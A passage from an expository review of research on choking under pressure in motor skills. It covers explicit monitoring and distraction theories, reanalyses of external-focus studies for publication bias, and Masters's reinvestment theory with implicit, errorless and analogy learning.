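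But that explanation does not fit Flegal and Anderson's results. Their less skilled golfers should have relied more on stated rules than the better ones did, yet only the better ones got worse. Describing the skill might harm beginners by distorting their rules and practised golfers by interfering with a procedure, while leaving a group in between unharmed. Nobody predicted that pattern, and two small experiments are not enough to establish it.

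The evidence from beginners is also weaker than it appears. Among those who learned with many errors, the people who described their putting were 1.5 putts ahead of those who didn't beforehand, and 1.7 behind afterwards. Nearly half the difference in improvement comes from the lead they already had, some of which they might have lost anyway. The two ways of learning also produced only slightly different numbers of rules. People who had made many errors described an average of 2.4 strategies they had tried, and people who had made few described 1.7.

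To compare the two ways of learning more directly, Chauvel and colleagues used each person's practice scores to predict how many putts they would hole from the new distance. Those who described their putting did 10 percent worse than predicted if they had made many errors while learning, and 2 percent worse if they had made few. But the harm from describing did not differ significantly between the two ways of learning. The experiment gives no sign that describing helps beginners, but it cannot show that describing a skill harms one kind of knowledge but not the other.

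Nobody appears to have published a direct replication of either golf-putting experiment. The evidence that describing a movement makes it harder to repeat still comes from groups of about 20 people, whereas Alogna and colleagues needed dozens of laboratories to get a precise estimate of the effect of describing a face. They also found that shifting the description by 20 minutes changed the size of the effect fourfold, and no one has varied the timing in the same way for movements.

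## How attending to the steps disrupts a practised skill

If Flegal and Anderson's golfers putted worse because they were still thinking about the stroke, researchers should be able to cause the same decline without asking people to describe what they do.

In 1984, the psychologist Roy Baumeister used this idea to explain choking under pressure, which means doing worse than usual when it matters most. He thought that people who badly want to succeed start watching how they perform to make sure they do it properly, and that this backfires because the conscious mind does not contain the knowledge that a practised skill depends on. Three of his six experiments drew people's attention to their own performance, and the other three put them under pressure with an audience, a cash incentive or implied competition. Both methods made people perform worse.

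One of the tasks was to roll a ball along a slight incline by moving two rods apart. Jackson, Ashford and Norsworthy (2006) report in *Attentional Focus, Dispositional Reinvestment, and Skilled Motor Performance Under Pressure* that people who were not usually self-conscious did better than others without pressure, but pressure harmed their performance more. Baumeister attributed this to self-conscious people being used to watching themselves perform. Later research on reinvestment, in which people use stated rules to control a movement that had become automatic, suggests instead that self-conscious people are more vulnerable to pressure.

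### How one movement becomes several

Baumeister's account does not cover what attention does to the movement, but Beilock and colleagues adopt a proposal by the psychologist Rich Masters that does. Under this proposal, a practised golfer runs the putting stroke as a single unit, in which each part leads to the next without a separate decision. Attending to the parts splits the unit, so the golfer has to start the backswing, the forward swing and the follow-through separately, much as a beginner does. This slows the stroke and allows mistakes between the parts, such as starting the forward swing too early.

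Even small risks at the joins add up. Suppose a golfer's stroke has six parts, with five joins between them, and the golfer gets each join right 98 percent of the time. Even if the golfer performs every part perfectly, the chance of at least one mistake is 1 − 0.98⁵, or nearly 10 percent. The figures are invented, but a skill could become unreliable in this way without the person forgetting any of it.

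According to explicit monitoring theory, pressure makes people attend to the steps of their own movement as they perform, and this skill-focused attention disrupts the skill. The theory predicts that such attention will harm experts more than beginners. Beginners already carry out the steps one at a time, so attending to them should do little harm and may help.

### Golfers and footballers

Beilock and colleagues tested the prediction on 21 experienced golfers, who tried to stop the ball on a target between 1.2 and 1.5 metres away. The golfers first made 20 practice putts. They then made 20 while listening for a particular tone and 20 while monitoring the swing so that they could say "stop" when the club came to rest, in an order that varied from golfer to golfer. On average, the ball stopped 15.1 centimetres from the target in practice, 13.7 when the golfers listened for tones and 19.4 when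 they monitored the swing. Monitoring the swing increased the average miss by more than a quarter compared with practice. The small improvement with the tones was not statistically significant.

However, the two tasks demanded attention at different times. A putt took about ten seconds, including assessing it, and the target tone came about once per putt, so it often sounded before the club moved. But the golfers always had to say "stop" at the end of the stroke. Perhaps any task that required an answer at that moment would have spoiled the putt.

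A second experiment avoided this problem. Ten novice footballers and ten experienced ones, who had played competitively for an average of 13 years, dribbled a ball round six cones. In one condition, they attended to the foot they were dribbling with and, at each tone, said whether its inside or outside had just touched the ball. In the other, they listened to a list of words and repeated the word "thorn" whenever they heard it. The researchers timed the tones to match when "thorn" occurred. All the players were right-footed, and they completed both conditions once with each foot. The table shows average times in seconds.

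| Group and foot | Practice | Attending to the foot | Listening for "thorn" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experienced, right | 6.85 | 8.38 | 6.55 |
| Experienced, left | 7.93 | 7.01 | 8.21 |
| Novice, right | 10.26 | 8.81 | 9.70 |
| Novice, left | 11.02 | 9.30 | 10.47 |

Attending to the foot slowed experienced players when they used their right foot and sped them up when they used their left, which was weaker. While attending to the foot, they were more than a second faster with the left than with the right. If naming the side of the foot were simply harder than listening for a word, it should have slowed them with either foot. Differences in personality or fitness between experts and novices cannot explain the result either, because the same people showed both effects.

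It is safer to compare the two attention conditions with each other than with practice, because their order varied, while the practice runs always came first. The novices were faster while listening for words than in practice, probably because they were still improving. It is also unclear how automatic the experienced players were with their left feet. Listening for words slowed them by less than 4 percent compared with practice, so by the usual dual-task test the left foot was nearly automatic too, unless continued improvement hid some of the slowing.

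Attending to the steps does not help beginners at every skill. *The Effect of Attentional Direction on Sub-Stages of Preparing for Motor Skill* reports that people pressing keys in sequence were generally slower when they had to attend to their keypresses than when they attended to something irrelevant, however much they had practised. The researchers suggest that the keypresses came too fast for people to tell easily which one had accompanied a tone. A novice footballer has more time to notice which side of the foot touched the ball. The same difficulty may have slowed Logan and Crump's typists when they had to type with one hand.

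### What batters notice under pressure

In the golf and football experiments, the researchers told people what to attend to. According to explicit monitoring theory, people under pressure also start attending to their movements without being told. Gray tested this in 2004 with expert baseball players in a batting simulator. From time to time a tone sounded, and the player had to say whether the bat was moving up or down at that moment.

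*Choking Under Pressure* (DeCaro, Thomas and colleagues, 2011) describes Gray's finding that players under pressure made more batting errors and moved less consistently, but judged the direction of the bat more accurately. If worry had simply left them with less attention to spare, they should have judged the bat less accurately too. Their extra attention to the bat did not necessarily cause the errors, because pressure might also have tensed their muscles. But the finding is more direct evidence than batting scores alone, because Gray also measured what the players noticed.

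Experiments that measure only where the ball stops cannot show whether a movement has split into parts. *Links Between Attention, Performance Pressure, and Movement in Skilled Motor Action* reviews studies of the movement itself, which link attention to changes in how variable and economical the movement is, how several joints coordinate and how people control it. These findings fit Masters's proposal, but a movement could become more variable or less economical without splitting into parts. The evidence that attention can harm a practised skill is therefore stronger than the evidence for how it does so.

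### Practising in front of a camera

Beilock and Carr tested explicit monitoring theory against distraction theory, which holds that pressure causes worries that leave too little attention for the task. They reasoned that people should get used to whatever condition causes choking if they practise under it. Practice while feeling watched should therefore protect them if the cause is self-monitoring, and practice with a second task should protect them if the cause is distraction.

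In the third experiment of their 2001 paper, after two on golfers' memories, Sian Beilock and Thomas Carr trained 54 novices to putt. Each novice made 270 putts. One group only putted. Another listened to recorded words while putting and repeated the word "cognition" whenever they heard it. The third putted in front of a video camera after being told that golf teachers and coaches would study the film. The researchers then removed the camera and the recording, and everyone made 18 more putts.

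The experimenters then added pressure by telling each person that they had a partner who had already improved by 20 percent, and that both would receive five dollars if the person did the same. Over the next 18 putts, the group with ordinary practice and the group that had practised with the recording both became significantly less accurate. The camera group improved slightly, but not quite significantly. Tiredness cannot explain the difference, because all three groups had made the same number of putts.

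Another 54 people went through the same three kinds of training with alphabet arithmetic, in which they judged whether statements such as "A + 2 = C" were true. Pressure did not harm any group's performance. They answered faster than before and were still about 95 percent accurate. Some of the extra speed may have come from practice, since the pressure test was always last.

Beilock and Carr argue that people learning alphabet arithmetic stop counting through the letters and start remembering the answers. At first, people took about 0.6 seconds longer to add four than to add two. By the pressure test, the difference had fallen to about 0.1 seconds, so they were probably remembering most of the answers. Remembering an answer doesn't involve a sequence of steps that attention could separate.

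The fourth experiment tested how 32 novices putted under pressure at two stages of learning. Half trained with the camera and half with the recorded words. After the first 27 training putts, both groups putted better under pressure than they had just before it. After another 225, the recorded-words group putted worse under pressure, while the camera group again improved.

The early improvement could have been ordinary learning, because the putts under pressure came after the putts without it. Beilock and Carr point out that accuracy fell as soon as the pressure ended, which learning would not explain. But training also resumed at that point, with the camera or the recording back on, and either might have made the putts harder. The later result is firmer because the two groups took the same test, and one improved while the other got worse.

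The camera may have protected people by getting them used to being judged, whether or not it made them attend to the stroke. Another finding fits explicit monitoring theory better than a general tolerance of pressure. Beilock reports that in 1997 Brian Lewis and Darwyn Linder reduced the harm from pressure by having people count backwards from 100 while they putted. If people choke at putting because worry takes up their attention, counting backwards should make them choke more.

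### When worry does the damage

Distraction theory better explains failures on tasks that depend on working memory. Beilock tested it with the arithmetic problems described earlier. To check whether the difference between 43 and 28 divides evenly by 5, for example, a person has to subtract, borrowing from the tens column, and hold the answer, 15, in mind while dividing it. A worry at that moment may make the person forget it.

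Across four experiments, pressure harmed people's performance only on problems that were both difficult and unfamiliar. It did not harm performance on easy problems, which require little working memory, or on hard problems that people had practised often enough to remember the answers. Explicit monitoring theory would not predict the harm, because beginners at these problems already attend to every step.

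Beilock's results for different tasks and stages of practice show where each theory applies:

| Task | What the person relies on | Effect of pressure |
|---|---|---|
| Putting, after long practice | A practised procedure | Worse |
| Putting, after 27 training putts | Steps held in working memory | Better |
| Hard arithmetic, unfamiliar | Steps held in working memory | Worse |
| Hard arithmetic, well practised | Remembered answers | No harm |
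| Alphabet arithmetic, practised | Mostly remembered answers | Faster |

Explicit monitoring theory explains the first two rows, and distraction theory explains the third. In the last two, the person has little to keep in working memory and no long procedure to disrupt. But new putters and people doing unfamiliar arithmetic both rely on steps held in working memory, and only the people doing arithmetic got worse. Beilock suggests that a novice's putt does not require storing one result while working out the next, so worry has less to interfere with. This is plausible, but she proposed it partly because novice putters had not choked.

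DeCaro and colleagues argue that the kind of pressure matters as well as the kind of task. They expected being watched to make people monitor themselves, and a reward to make them think about whether they would get it. To test this, they had people learn from feedback to sort squares containing coloured symbols into two groups. Sometimes the rule was easy to put into words, such as red symbols in one group and green in the other. In other cases, a square belonged in the first group if it had at least two of three particular features, a rule people seldom work out in words but can learn to apply.

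Pressure from a reward made people worse at learning a simple rule, and being watched made them worse at learning a complicated one. Being watched also harmed performance on a task in which people learn to respond quickly to a sequence of positions on a screen. So explicit monitoring, or attending to the steps of a skill, can harm skills outside sport if people perform them without much deliberate thought.

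Beilock and Carr's putting results do not fit this scheme neatly. Beilock and Carr put practised putters under pressure with money and a partner who would lose out if they failed. DeCaro and colleagues say a similar scenario contains no pressure from being watched. By their account, the pressure should have distracted the putters, which does little harm to a practised putt, but they putted worse. They may have felt watched anyway, because an experimenter measured every putt.

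### Does attending to any part of the movement do harm?

A golfer who thinks about where to aim is attending to the task without monitoring the swing. Beilock and colleagues expect that attention to plans and results, unlike attention to the steps, will not harm experts' performance and may help it, since it may keep their minds off the steps.

Jackson and colleagues let skilled footballers choose what to attend to, which partly answers Arsal and colleagues' objection that experimenters had made that choice. Twenty-five university players dribbled round cones, and in one condition each set a goal for how to dribble. They averaged 5.38 seconds with no extra instruction, 5.79 with their own goal in mind, and 6.20 when they had to monitor which side of the foot touched the ball.

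Sixteen players had chosen goals about movement, such as "keep loose with knees bent". Eight had chosen goals about position, such as "keep over the ball with my body", and one goal fitted neither category. Only the movement goals slowed players down. The researchers divided the goals this way after they saw that goals had done harm. The players also picked their own goals, so those who chose movement goals may have differed from the rest. Eight people are too few to show that thinking about position is harmless.

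Players may already think about position when they dribble, so a goal about it would give them nothing new to think about. Jackson and colleagues accept that monitoring hands or feet might do harm partly because it means doing a familiar skill in an unfamiliar way. But calling out letters or listening for "thorn" while dribbling is also unfamiliar, and neither task slowed skilled players down.

The researchers' other experiment, on hockey players, is harder for explicit monitoring theory to explain. The players dribbled a ball round ten cones, and whenever a tone sounded they either said which way their left hand was facing or named a random letter. Without pressure, they were 0.44 seconds slower when monitoring the hand than when only dribbling, and 0.24 seconds faster when naming letters. Under pressure, when they were filmed for what they believed was a national training film, the differences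 grew to 0.66 and 0.41 seconds.

If pressure harms players by making them monitor their hands, it should make little difference to players who already do so. The researchers predicted this, but pressure slowed those players too. They suggest that people can monitor a movement more or less closely, or that monitoring a movement does some harm and trying to control it does more. On the second explanation, a player told only to report on the hand might start correcting it once the camera was on. Either explanation could be right, but both make the theory harder to test, because it no longer predicts how much harm a given instruction should do. In *Putting Pressure on Theories of Choking*, Christensen, Sutton and McIlwain reject the wider conclusion that experiments like these show that self-focused attention causes choking.

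Extra time may also give experts more opportunity to interfere with their own skill. Scientific American describes a 2008 experiment in which Beilock told golfers either to take their time or to putt as quickly as they could. Novices struggled when they hurried, while experts did worse when they took their time. Explicit monitoring theory would predict this, but slowing down also changes a golfer's practised rhythm, whatever the golfer is thinking about.

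### The body or its effect

Many coaches recommend that people at every level attend to the effect of a movement instead of to their body. This recommendation comes from a 1998 paper by Gabriele Wulf and colleagues, who found that people learned to use a ski simulator better if they attended to its wheels than to their feet. Researchers use the term "external focus" for attention to the intended effect and "internal focus" for attention to the body.

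In *Superiority of External Attentional Focus for Motor Performance and Learning*, Chua, Jimenez-Diaz and colleagues (2021) combined the results of this research, using 73 studies of immediate performance and 40 of learning. They found that an external focus was better for both, and that the advantage did not depend significantly on age, health or skill. They also concluded that no amount of missing research could reduce the advantage to zero.

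McKay, Corson and colleagues (2024), in *Reporting bias, not external focus*, reanalysed the same results, allowing for the possibility that favourable findings had been published more often than unfavourable ones. The table compares the two analyses. The effects are in standard deviations, so 0.5 would mean that the average person with an external focus did half a standard deviation better. Retention means doing the same task again later, and transfer means doing a changed version of it.

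| Outcome | Original estimate | Corrected estimate | Range after correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Performance | 0.26 | 0.01 | 0 to 0.17 |
| Retention | 0.58 | 0.15 | −0.17 to 0.74 |
| Transfer | 0.58 | 0.09 | −0.21 to 0.62 |

The correction relies on small studies giving more erratic results than large ones. Suppose an external focus makes no difference, and journals publish only statistically significant results in its favour. A study with 10 people in each group needs an effect of about 0.9 to be significant, while one with 100 in each group needs only about 0.3. Published effects will therefore be larger in small studies than in large ones. Extending a line through these results to an imaginary study of unlimited size gives an estimate close to the true effect of zero.

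McKay and colleagues also used models that estimate how many results are missing because they were not significant or favoured an internal focus. Chua and colleagues had assumed that a study's chance of being published depended only on whether its result was statistically significant in the expected direction. If journals also prefer results that nearly reach significance, or dislike results that point the other way, the advantage of an external focus can disappear. Nobody knows which assumption is right, so McKay and colleagues combined 36 models and gave more weight to those that fitted the published results better.

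The correction is more conclusive for performance than for learning. The performance results were nearly six times more likely if an external focus has no average effect than if it has one. For retention, the ratio was only 1.3, and the range still includes a large benefit. The effects also varied widely between studies. Whether an internal or external focus is better may depend on the situation, but differences in method could also explain the variation, and the analysis could not separate these two explanations.

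The results for expert golfers and footballers still stand, because those experiments made a different comparison. Studies of external focus compare two things a performer could attend to, such as the feet and the wheels. Beilock and colleagues compared attending to the movement with attending to something irrelevant, and asked whether the difference depended on skill. The golfers who said "stop" putted worse even though they were attending to the club, which McKay and colleagues give as an example of an external focus. Whether a golfer monitors the stroke as it happens may matter more than whether they think about the arms or the club.

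*Effects of focus of attention on baseball batting performance* (2007) compared how college baseball players batted when they attended to their hands, the bat, irrelevant tones or the ball leaving the bat. The highly skilled players batted best when they attended to the ball leaving the bat, which is a result of the swing rather than a part of it. This fits the idea that attending to the steps of a practised skill disrupts it.

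The correction still gives reason to suspect the same bias in the expert studies. They are small, with 21 golfers and ten experienced footballers in the experiments by Beilock and colleagues, and journals may have been less willing to publish experiments in which attention did no harm. But Jackson and colleagues found the same pattern in a separate laboratory, with 33 hockey players and 25 footballers. Skilled players probably get worse when they have to report on their hands or feet as they move, but the size of the effect will remain uncertain until researchers repeat these experiments with larger groups and preregistered plans.

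## Learning a skill with few rules to put into words

When pressure makes golfers watch their own stroke, they may also try to correct it, and for that they need some idea of what a good stroke involves. Rich Masters built a theory on this point. Explicit monitoring theory blames the attention itself, while Masters blames what people do with it, which suggests a remedy: teach beginners in a way that leaves them few rules to fall back on. The argument in Masters (1992), in *Implicit knowledge, stress and skill failure*, runs roughly as follows:

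1. Pressure makes people turn their attention to how they are performing.
2. They then try to control the movement with rules they learned earlier, such as "keep the wrists firm".
3. Controlling a movement by rules disturbs it if it has become automatic.
4. People who learned few rules have little to control the movement with, so pressure should do them less harm.

Masters called the return to rules "reinvestment". Implicit motor learning is learning a movement in a way that leaves learners with few rules they can put into words.

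The last step of the argument holds only if people under pressure mostly reuse old rules instead of inventing new ones. Someone who remembers no rules can still make one up, by watching themselves or by recalling what golfers on television seem to do.

### Putting while calling out letters

Masters tested the idea on 40 people who were new to putting. They hit 100 putts a day for five days, up a slope from 1.5 metres away. Masters divided them into five groups of eight.

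One group read a page of coaching instructions before each of the first four sessions. The instructions included standing with their heels 25 to 30 centimetres apart, placing the ball opposite the inside of the left heel, taking a short backswing, and keeping their head still until they heard the ball drop. Two groups received no instructions but had to call out a random letter whenever a metronome clicked, every 1.5 seconds at first and every second from the third day. Keeping the letters random takes up working memory, so these people should have had little left for forming rules about putting. The last two groups worked out for themselves how to putt.

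On the fifth day the letter groups no longer had to call out letters, and Masters put three of the groups under pressure. He told them that their £12 fee could rise to £15 or fall to £1, depending on what a golf expert thought of their putting. A man in a golf pullover then went behind a one-way mirror. He could leave by a hidden exit, and a recording of his coughing made it seem that he was still there.

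Masters measured heart rates for three minutes before the putting began and made the announcement in the second minute. The table gives the heart rates for the first and third minutes, in beats per minute.

| How they learned | Pressure on day five | Heart rate | Putts holed, compared with day four |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coaching instructions | Yes | 81.4, then 84.7 | Slightly fewer |
| Calling out letters | Yes | 79.0, then 83.4 | More |
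| Calling out letters | No | 81.9, then 83.1 | More |
| On their own | Yes | 81.8, then 85.7 | Slightly fewer |
| On their own | No | 74.6, then 74.6 | More |

Afterwards, everyone wrote down what they had noticed that mattered for a perfect putt. Masters counted only statements about technique, so "I did it by feel" did not qualify. The group with the coaching instructions wrote the most rules. The two letter groups wrote far fewer than the two groups who had learned on their own. This second result is more informative because nobody had taught these four groups any rules. The letter groups reported few rules even though they had just made 100 putts without the letters, which gave them some chance to form rules.

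The evidence about pressure is much weaker. Neither of the two declines was statistically significant, and Masters described them as trends. The changes in those two groups did differ significantly from the changes in the other three. But two of the other three were under no pressure, so some of the difference may come from the pressure and not from how people had learned.

Mullen, Hardy and Jones (1996), in *Knowledge and conscious control of motor actions under stress*, also objected that the letter group under pressure may have gone on improving only because it no longer had to call out letters, which made its task easier. Masters's design partly addresses this, because the letter group under no pressure also stopped calling out letters and improved by about the same amount. If pressure had done harm, the group under pressure should have improved less. But with eight people in each group,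 Masters could easily have missed moderate harm.

Mullen and colleagues repeated the experiment with 32 people and added a group who kept calling out letters under pressure. Both letter groups continued to improve, while the group that had learned from instructions did not. The researchers had expected pressure to harm the added group's performance as much as that of the group with instructions, which would have counted against Masters.

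This supports Masters, but calling out letters may itself protect people by keeping their minds off the stroke, as counting backwards seems to have done in Lewis and Linder's experiment. One letter group may therefore have improved because its task was easier than before, and the other because it had a distraction. A lack of rules would explain both results with a single cause, which counts in its favour, though the groups were small.

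The putters were also still some way from putting automatically. On the fourth day they holed about 42 percent of their putts. Masters compared this with 78 percent for good amateurs putting from the same distance, though without the steep slope. He accepted that 400 putts were too few to make a stroke fully automatic, so his experiment was at best a partial test of a theory about automatic movements.

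### Starting so close that it is hard to miss

Having learners call out random letters while they practise is a poor way to teach. The letter groups generally putted worse than the others during practice. After a second experiment, with 46 novices, Masters concluded that their putting improved when the letters stopped because they had more attention to spare. He also doubted that many 13-year-old boys would shout random letters in front of their friends. And because people get better at doing two things at once, a coach would have to keep finding new distractions.

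Errorless learning makes mistakes rare, so people have little reason to look for rules. In Chauvel and colleagues' experiment, the beginners who started putting close to the hole and then moved back learned this way. The name is not quite accurate, since even they missed some putts.

Errorless learning, in which people practise with few errors, only sometimes reduces the number of rules they state. Kal and colleagues found 12 comparisons in which researchers had counted these rules, and errorless learners stated significantly fewer in seven. In four of the 12, the other group had received explicit instructions and so had rules to repeat. In the remaining eight, the other group had practised with more errors, and errorless learners stated fewer rules in four.

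Wong, Yuen and colleagues (2026) examined whether people also learn better this way in *A systematic review and meta-analysis of the effects of errorless motor learning*, which combined results from 29 articles with 1,509 participants. They distinguished success, such as whether a ball went in, from accuracy, such as how far it stopped from the target. The effects below are in standard deviations, and positive numbers favour errorless learning.

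| Outcome | Who learned | Effect | Statistically significant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success | Everyone | 0.05 | No |
| Success | People with impairments | 0.80 | Yes |
| Accuracy | Everyone | 0.85 | Yes |
| Accuracy | Children | 0.66 | Yes |
| Accuracy | People with impairments | 0.87 | Yes |

Young adults did not gain significantly on either measure, so the method has no consistent advantage over ordinary practice. The results for children and for people with impairments look more promising, but Wong and colleagues rated the certainty of the evidence as low or very low. Any benefits may have nothing to do with rules, because a child who keeps succeeding may simply be more willing to practise. The review left out tests with a second task and did not examine performance under pressure, so it cannot show whether errorless learning makes a skill harder to disrupt.

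### A triangle in place of a list

In analogy learning, a coach teaches a movement through one image or metaphor. For example, the coach might tell people to shoot a basketball free throw as if putting cookies into a jar on a high shelf. The image has to be something the learner already knows well.

The best-known analogy is for topspin, in which the top of the ball turns forwards. Topspin makes the ball dip, so a player can hit it hard and still land it on the table or court. To produce topspin, the player has to swing upwards as well as forwards. Masters, who also coached tennis and squash, told tennis players to imagine a right-angled triangle, bring the racket squarely up its longest side, and think of nothing else. In *Analogy learning* (2001), Liao and Masters used the triangle to teach the topspin forehand in table tennis.

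Suppose the base of the triangle points towards the net and is 40 centimetres long, and the upright side at the far end is 30 centimetres high, so the hypotenuse is 50 centimetres long. A bat travelling up the hypotenuse at 10 metres a second moves forwards at 8 metres a second and upwards at 6. The forward movement sends the ball over the net, and the upward movement brushes the back of the ball and spins it. A bat that moved only along the base would produce little topspin, and one that moved straight up would give the ball plenty of spin but hardly any speed. The learner doesn't need any of these figures, which are only illustrative.

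Masters contrasted the triangle with the usual instructions for the same stroke in tennis. The table combines rules he thought the analogy contains with others from a 1975 tennis manual he quotes.

| Rule | Does the triangle cover it? |
|---|---|
| Brush up from beneath the ball | Yes, the hypotenuse starts low and rises |
| Finish with the racket above the ball | Yes, the hypotenuse ends high |
| Keep the wrist firm | Partly, since a loose wrist makes it hard to keep the racket square |
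| Step across with the left leg at 45 degrees | No |
| Stand sideways to the net | No |
| Bend the elbow slightly | No |
| Meet the ball in front of the left toe | No |

The triangle therefore replaces the rules about the path of the racket and leaves the feet and elbow to the learner, which may be enough. The manual's passage is much longer but leaves out the instruction to brush up the back of the ball. A reader who closely followed its advice to keep the racket level while moving it forwards might produce little spin. Masters said most people manage the triangle immediately, though he admitted this was a coach's boast. He also thought coaches should still give rules to someone who is doing something badly wrong, such as holding a pool cue by the wrong end.

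Liao and Masters compared three groups of table-tennis novices. One learned from explicit rules, one practised while calling out random letters, and one learned from the triangle analogy. The analogy and letter groups reported about the same number of rules, fewer than the group taught by rules. When everyone then had to count backwards while playing, the rule-taught group's strokes deteriorated significantly more than those of the other two.

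### What the rule counts show

Later experiments have repeatedly found that people who learn by analogy can state fewer rules than people taught by explicit instruction. Kal and colleagues report this result in all 12 comparisons that measured it. *Use your imagination for better performance* (Carnero-Díaz, Pecci and Camacho-Lazarraga, 2025) combined 16 randomised trials and found a difference of 1.48 standard deviations. If the numbers of rules follow a bell curve, the average analogy learner states fewer rules than about 93 percent of people taught explicitly.

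Some of this difference comes from how the experiments were designed. In all 12 comparisons, the other group had received explicit instructions. People who have just read a list of rules can repeat it whether or not they used it, while people who have heard only about a triangle have little to repeat. To find out whether an analogy stops people from forming their own rules, researchers need to compare it with an equally short instruction or with no instruction. Masters's experiment with the letters included groups who received no instructions, so it is better evidence that a learning method can prevent people from forming rules.

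Being told less might also explain why analogy learners sometimes perform better, since a beginner can easily get lost in a long list of rules. But Carnero-Díaz and colleagues found that analogies improved performance more than explicit instruction when the two contained similar numbers of rules, which gives some reason to think the image itself helps.

Despite these complications, there is good evidence that analogy learning and a distracting second task leave people with fewer rules to state. This does not show that the movement becomes automatic sooner or holds up better under pressure, and the evidence for those claims is so far much weaker.

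### Does the movement become automatic sooner?

If people who learn with few rules never depend on working memory to control the movement, a second task should disturb them less, even early in practice. Kal and colleagues looked for this effect in 25 trials with 1,040 people, which provided 39 comparisons between implicit and explicit methods. They counted an external focus as an implicit method, along with analogies, easy starts and second tasks.

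Most comparisons showed no difference, but nine favoured implicit learning and two favoured explicit learning. Those two came from the same balancing experiment, which had tested people twice. If the methods were equally good and the 11 comparisons were independent, a split at least as uneven as nine to two would happen by chance about one time in 15. The evidence therefore leans slightly towards implicit learning.

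The trials could easily have missed a real advantage, because they averaged only 14 people per group. But some of the groups that did better with a second task also did better without one, so they may have learned more, whether or not the movement had become more automatic. Researchers also rarely measured how much performance on the second task dropped.

Most trials had only one practice session. Any advantage of learning with few rules should be largest that early, because people who start from rules should also stop needing them with enough practice. In *Table tennis performance following explicit and analogy learning over 10,000 repetitions*, Koedijker, Oudejans and Beek (2008) had people hit 10,000 forehands over six weekly sessions. According to the review by Kal and colleagues, the analogy group still stated fewer rules than the explicit group, but a second task disturbed the two groups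 about equally.

In *The Influence of Analogy Instructions on Motor Skills*, van Duijn (2018) tested people on a hockey pass when they also had to make a decision. Those who had learned the pass by analogy were more accurate than those taught by explicit instructions. Recordings of electrical activity in the brain suggested that the analogy group was doing less verbal processing, but van Duijn found no sign that the analogy had made planning the movement more efficient. An analogy may therefore help by leaving people more attention for other things, without making the movement more automatic.

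### Does it hold up better under pressure?

In the trials that Carnero-Díaz and colleagues combined, people who learned by analogy outperformed those taught by explicit instruction by 0.29 standard deviations, a small but statistically significant advantage. Under stress, the estimated advantage was 0.62 but not significant (p = 0.18).

The estimate of 0.62 is larger than 0.29, so it is not evidence that analogies stop working under stress, but it is very imprecise. Its p-value of 0.18 implies a range of roughly −0.3 to 1.5, from a slight disadvantage to a very large benefit. Analogy learners did better under stress than people who had received neither an analogy nor explicit rules, by 1.18, a difference of borderline significance.

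The review also reports figures for later tests of retention that are hard to believe. They give analogy learners an advantage of 5.72 standard deviations over control groups and 7.25 over people taught by explicit instruction. Men are on average about two standard deviations taller than women. An effect of 7.25 would mean that practically everyone who learned by analogy did better than everyone who learned from rules. Numbers like these can arise when someone mistakes a standard error for a standard deviation, which would multiply the effect by nearly four in a trial with 14 people in each group. It is unknown whether that happened here, but the retention figures should not count as evidence until somebody has checked them. These figures, the high risk of bias in the trials and the large differences between their results are also reasons for some caution about the review's other estimates.

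Children and beginners were most likely to benefit from analogies, while more skilled players may do better with rules. *Effects of instructions on performance outcome and movement patterns* reports table tennis experiments in which novices hit the ball better after learning by analogy, but junior national players did better after training with rules. Established players may have a particular fault to correct, which a rule can describe more precisely than an analogy can.

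### Testing the steps of the argument

Researchers can also test Masters's argument without teaching a new skill, by putting people under pressure and measuring how much they try to control their movements. *Conscious motor processing and the pressure-performance relationship* (Sullivan, Uiga and colleagues, 2022) reviewed 29 such studies with 904 participants and counted how many individual results supported each link in the argument.

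| Link | Results available | Share supporting it |
|---|---|---|
| Pressure makes performance worse | 80 | 53% |
| Pressure increases conscious attention to or control of the movement | 56 | 64% |
| People whose conscious control increases more also get worse | 12 | 42% |

The reviewers concluded that pressure generally makes people attend to their movements or try to control them, as Gray's baseball players seem to have done. Support was stronger for everyday movements such as standing and walking (79 percent) than for sport (48 percent).

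The last link matters most to Masters, because people might attend to their movements under pressure but get worse for some other reason. Only six studies examined it, with mixed results. Two of them tested directly whether conscious control explained the effect of pressure on performance, and neither found that it did. Distraction explained the effect in the study of tennis serves, and changes in heart rate and effort explained it in the study of golf putting.

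Counting results in this way gives a small study that found nothing the same weight as a large one, so a low percentage may partly reflect small samples. The review also excluded experiments that had changed how people learned, some of which support the link. The link therefore remains unproven, but it has not been refuted. Many of the measures also did not distinguish watching a movement from trying to control it, the distinction that sets Masters's theory apart.

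### Are some people more likely to reinvest?

Masters thought that some people have a stronger habit of controlling their movements than others. To measure it, he and two colleagues gave 144 students 75 questions from existing questionnaires about absent-mindedness, brooding and self-consciousness. Answers to 20 of the questions tended to be correlated, and those questions became the Reinvestment Scale. People who took it again four months later got fairly similar scores, with a correlation of 0.74.

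The questions have little to do with movement. They include "I'm constantly examining my motives" and "Do you have trouble making up your mind?" Someone could say yes to both without ever thinking about how they swing a golf club.

The early results were still encouraging. Among 14 people from the putting experiment, higher scorers tended to get worse under pressure, with a correlation of 0.59. Masters then asked the president and captain of the university's squash and tennis clubs to rate how often 24 players choked. Their ratings correlated at 0.64 with the players' scores. But the officials may have been judging who looked nervous, and a nervous person would probably score highly on questions about worry and self-consciousness. In another experiment, people moved a ring along a bent rod without touching it, and pressure made neither high nor low scorers worse. Masters suggested that the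 task had too few rules to reinvest.

In 2005 Masters and colleagues published a ten-item questionnaire on how self-conscious people are about the way they move and how much they try to control their movements. *A meta-analysis of the association between movement specific reinvestment and motor performance* (Tang, Mak and colleagues, 2023) combined 410 results from 29 studies that had used the questionnaire. Overall, people's scores were unrelated to how well they performed, but under psychological pressure, people with higher scores did significantly worse.

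Masters's theory predicts this pattern, since a habit of controlling one's movements should do the most harm when pressure brings it out. But Tang and colleagues also found a negative relationship in tasks that involved handling objects and in tasks measured by speed, and the theory does not obviously explain either. High scorers may also be more anxious, in which case worry could harm their performance under pressure even if rules played no part. Masters co-wrote both this review and the one on pressure, so hostility to the theory cannot explain their cautious conclusions.

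### What can a coach do about it?

If people choke because they reinvest, a remedy should most help those who are most inclined to reinvest. *Approaches to Manage Performance Breakdowns Due to Reinvestment in Sports Tasks* (Grove, Voigt and Raab, 2024) reviewed 17 interventions with 996 participants in total. Six changed how people learned a skill, nine changed what they paid attention to while performing, and two dealt with a possible trigger for reinvestment.

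Thirteen of the interventions maintained or improved performance. Only four had effects specific to reinvestment, such as helping only high scorers or removing the link between a person's score and how much they got worse. All four changed what people attended to, so none of the six that changed how people learned had such effects. An intervention can therefore improve performance without working the way Masters proposed.

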